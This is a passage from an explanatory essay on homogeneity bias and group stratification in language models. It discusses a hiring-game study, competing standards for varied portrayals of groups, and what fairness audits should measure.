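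The models' choices varied from game to game, so they did not come mainly from associations with the invented names. After a Tufa succeeded as a doctor, a model tended to keep hiring Tufas as doctors. This did not worsen its results, since any other candidate would have done as well, but it left the city segregated. The models were also poor at learning real differences between groups. When each group was best at one type of job, two models named the best group only 26 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

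This is a different form of stereotyping from homogeneity bias. Wu and colleagues measured how models distribute jobs between groups, not whether they describe a group's members as alike. The two are related because a model that generalises from one Tufa to the next treats group members as interchangeable. But a model could generalise this way in a hiring game and still write varied stories about Tufas, or write similar stories about them without generalising in the game.

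The remedies also overlap with those for prejudice. In a version about resettling refugees, telling the models each person's age and education reduced stratification by 0.70, while hair colour and tattoo shape reduced it by 0.42. Relevant facts about individuals gave the models something other than ethnicity to base their decisions on. Making diversity an explicit part of the goal was the most reliable remedy, and brought almost every model except Gemini below the score for random assignment. Wu and colleagues warn that this could lower the number of successful hires if groups really differ in, for example, education.

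### Four standards and ten biographies

Suppose a user asks for ten short biographies of fictional Black women. The model writes about four community organisers, three teachers, two doctors and a lawyer. Every biography ends with the woman overcoming hardship and inspiring the next generation. The probability of differentiation is 0.70 for occupation and zero for the ending. Researchers have proposed or implied at least four standards for judging such a set.

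**A portrayal could match the group's real variety.** This applies the distributional standard of Sorensen and colleagues within a group. The model would draw ages, occupations, places and families in the same proportions as among real Black women in the relevant country and period. Hardship would still appear, but only as often as it shapes real lives. This standard is appealing for its accuracy, and it is the only one of the four that can be used to judge whether a difference in variety between two groups is an error.

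Matching a group's real distribution is a hard standard to apply to ten texts. A way of life shared by 5 per cent of the group would be missing from about 60 per cent of randomly drawn sets of ten (0.95¹⁰), so even a model that matched the distribution perfectly would usually leave out many kinds of people. There are also no statistics for plots or temperaments, as there are for occupations. Finally, some real distributions result from exclusion. Biographies set in a period when few Black women could become doctors should reflect that, but a careers poster for schoolchildren arguably should not.

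One possible standard is **equal variety for every group**. Lee and colleagues' measure, which counts any gap between groups as homogeneity bias, implies this. By this standard, the ten biographies should be as varied as ten biographies of White women from the same prompt. An auditor can check this without collecting any data about real people, which explains much of the standard's popularity. However, a model that wrote ten dull biographies of each group would also pass.

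Portraying two groups as equally varied is also inaccurate if the real groups differ in variety. Suppose that 90 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another live in cities. The probability of differentiation is 0.18 for the first group and 0.48 for the second. To make them equal, a model could portray only 60 per cent of the first group as living in cities, which is 30 percentage points too low. But the first group might be more varied in religion or occupation, so there may be no single answer to which group is more diverse.

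**A fair portrayal could let members speak for themselves.** Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's argument against replacing human participants supports this approach. If the biographies are meant to teach a class what Black women's lives are like, the model should direct the user to memoirs, interviews and oral histories instead of inventing people. Real accounts contain details that no label would suggest, and their authors chose what to tell. The objection is that published accounts favour famous people, and that many requests, such as a designer's request for ten sample app profiles, don't call for testimony. A model that wrote about White women but declined to write about Black women would also provide unequal service.

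One standard is to **avoid demographic personas altogether**. Its supporters worry that a persona prompt treats race or gender as the essence of a person. Psychologists try to reduce prejudice in a similar way, called decategorisation, by having people deal with one another as individuals and use group labels as little as possible. Brauer and Er-rafiy doubt that this works for people who are invested in their group. The same difficulty arises here because the user asked for Black women. A model could still plan ten people by their work, age, temperament and troubles before deciding where race matters in each life. But if race never mattered in any of their lives, the set would be varied only by leaving out something that many Black women consider important.

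These standards conflict less once the purpose is clear. For fiction, it is sensible to plan individuals first and useful to check the result against real statistics. A survey simulation should be judged only by how well it matches real people. When a text is meant as evidence of what members of a group think or have lived through, it should come from those members.

All of the standards allow some biographies to be less than admirable. Er-rafiy and Brauer argue that an entirely positive portrayal still presents a group as uniform, and that viewers may resent it as manipulation. Brauer et al. (2012) add that linking a group with positive ideas has changed people's implicit associations but not their answers on prejudice scales. A better set of biographies might include a bored accountant and a woman who cheats at cards. The poster's designers balanced their descriptions so that the people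 seemed, on average, neither very likeable nor very dislikeable. This is a reasonable precaution against replacing one stereotype with a worse one.

### Tasks in which answers should not vary

Dhingra's point that a factual question should always get the same answer also applies to how a model treats people. If ten Black women ask a model for the safe dose of a painkiller, the answers they get should differ only for medical reasons. Ten job applicants with equivalent CVs should get equivalent ratings. Extra variety in these tasks is inconsistency, so a developer who increased variety everywhere to fix the biographies would make the model less fair.

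Some tasks need both consistency and variety. A model that helps a doctor explain high blood pressure should give every patient the same facts, but the example patients it invents should vary. A hiring system should apply the same criteria to everyone, but it may need to try candidates from several groups before it has enough evidence to judge what predicts success. Developers therefore have to specify which part of an output should vary, and a single diversity score for a whole model does not distinguish between the parts.

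### What an audit should report

Most fairness tests score one output at a time and compare the averages for different groups. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) studies hiring decisions this way across 29 models and 177 occupations. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* describes an audit in which models rated women and people of colour more favourably than White men with the same application.

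Such tests are useful, but they don't measure variety. Ten copies of one flattering biography would do as well on them, or on a count of negative traits, as ten different biographies that are equally flattering. Error rates can also miss a lack of variety, since a model can be right equally often about two groups while varying its guesses for one group and guessing the same thing about everyone in the other. A good result on a standard test may even be misleading. In Wu and colleagues' study, the models that did better on BBQ, a common question-answering test of social bias, stratified groups more in the hiring game.

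An audit of homogeneity has to compare outputs with one another. It should report:

- **The variety within each group**, as well as the gaps between groups. Otherwise, a developer could close a gap by making the portrayal of White men more uniform.
- **Separate results for different features**, such as occupation, setting, goal and ending, alongside an embedding score. The ten biographies above look fairly varied by occupation and completely uniform by ending.
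- **A human comparison for each group** where one exists, using the ratio of the model's variance to that of real members. Where none exists, the audit should call the result a gap and leave open whether it is an error.
- **The average portrayal of each group**, because a model can have the right amount of variety around the wrong average.
- **Results for several ways of signalling identity**, including labels, names and no stated identity, at the settings that users actually get.
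- **Margins of error** based on resampling whole texts and prompts, not pairs of texts.
- **The share of texts that are coherent and plausible**, since nonsense can also raise a diversity score.

Every group needs the same number of texts, because small samples look less varied. With n texts, the measured probability of differentiation averages (1 − 1/n) times its true value. A true value of 0.80 would average 0.72 in sets of ten texts and 0.798 in sets of 500. An auditor who compared sets of different sizes could therefore find a gap where none exists.

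An auditor who wants to claim that a gap harms people would also have to test readers. One group could read ten of the model's stories about Black women, another could read ten stories that are more varied but equally flattering and well written, and a third could read about something else. A week later, all three groups would say how varied they think Black women are and then judge job applications, as the students in France did. Comparing the first group with the third would show whether the model's stories cause harm, and comparing the first with the second would show what more varied stories could improve.
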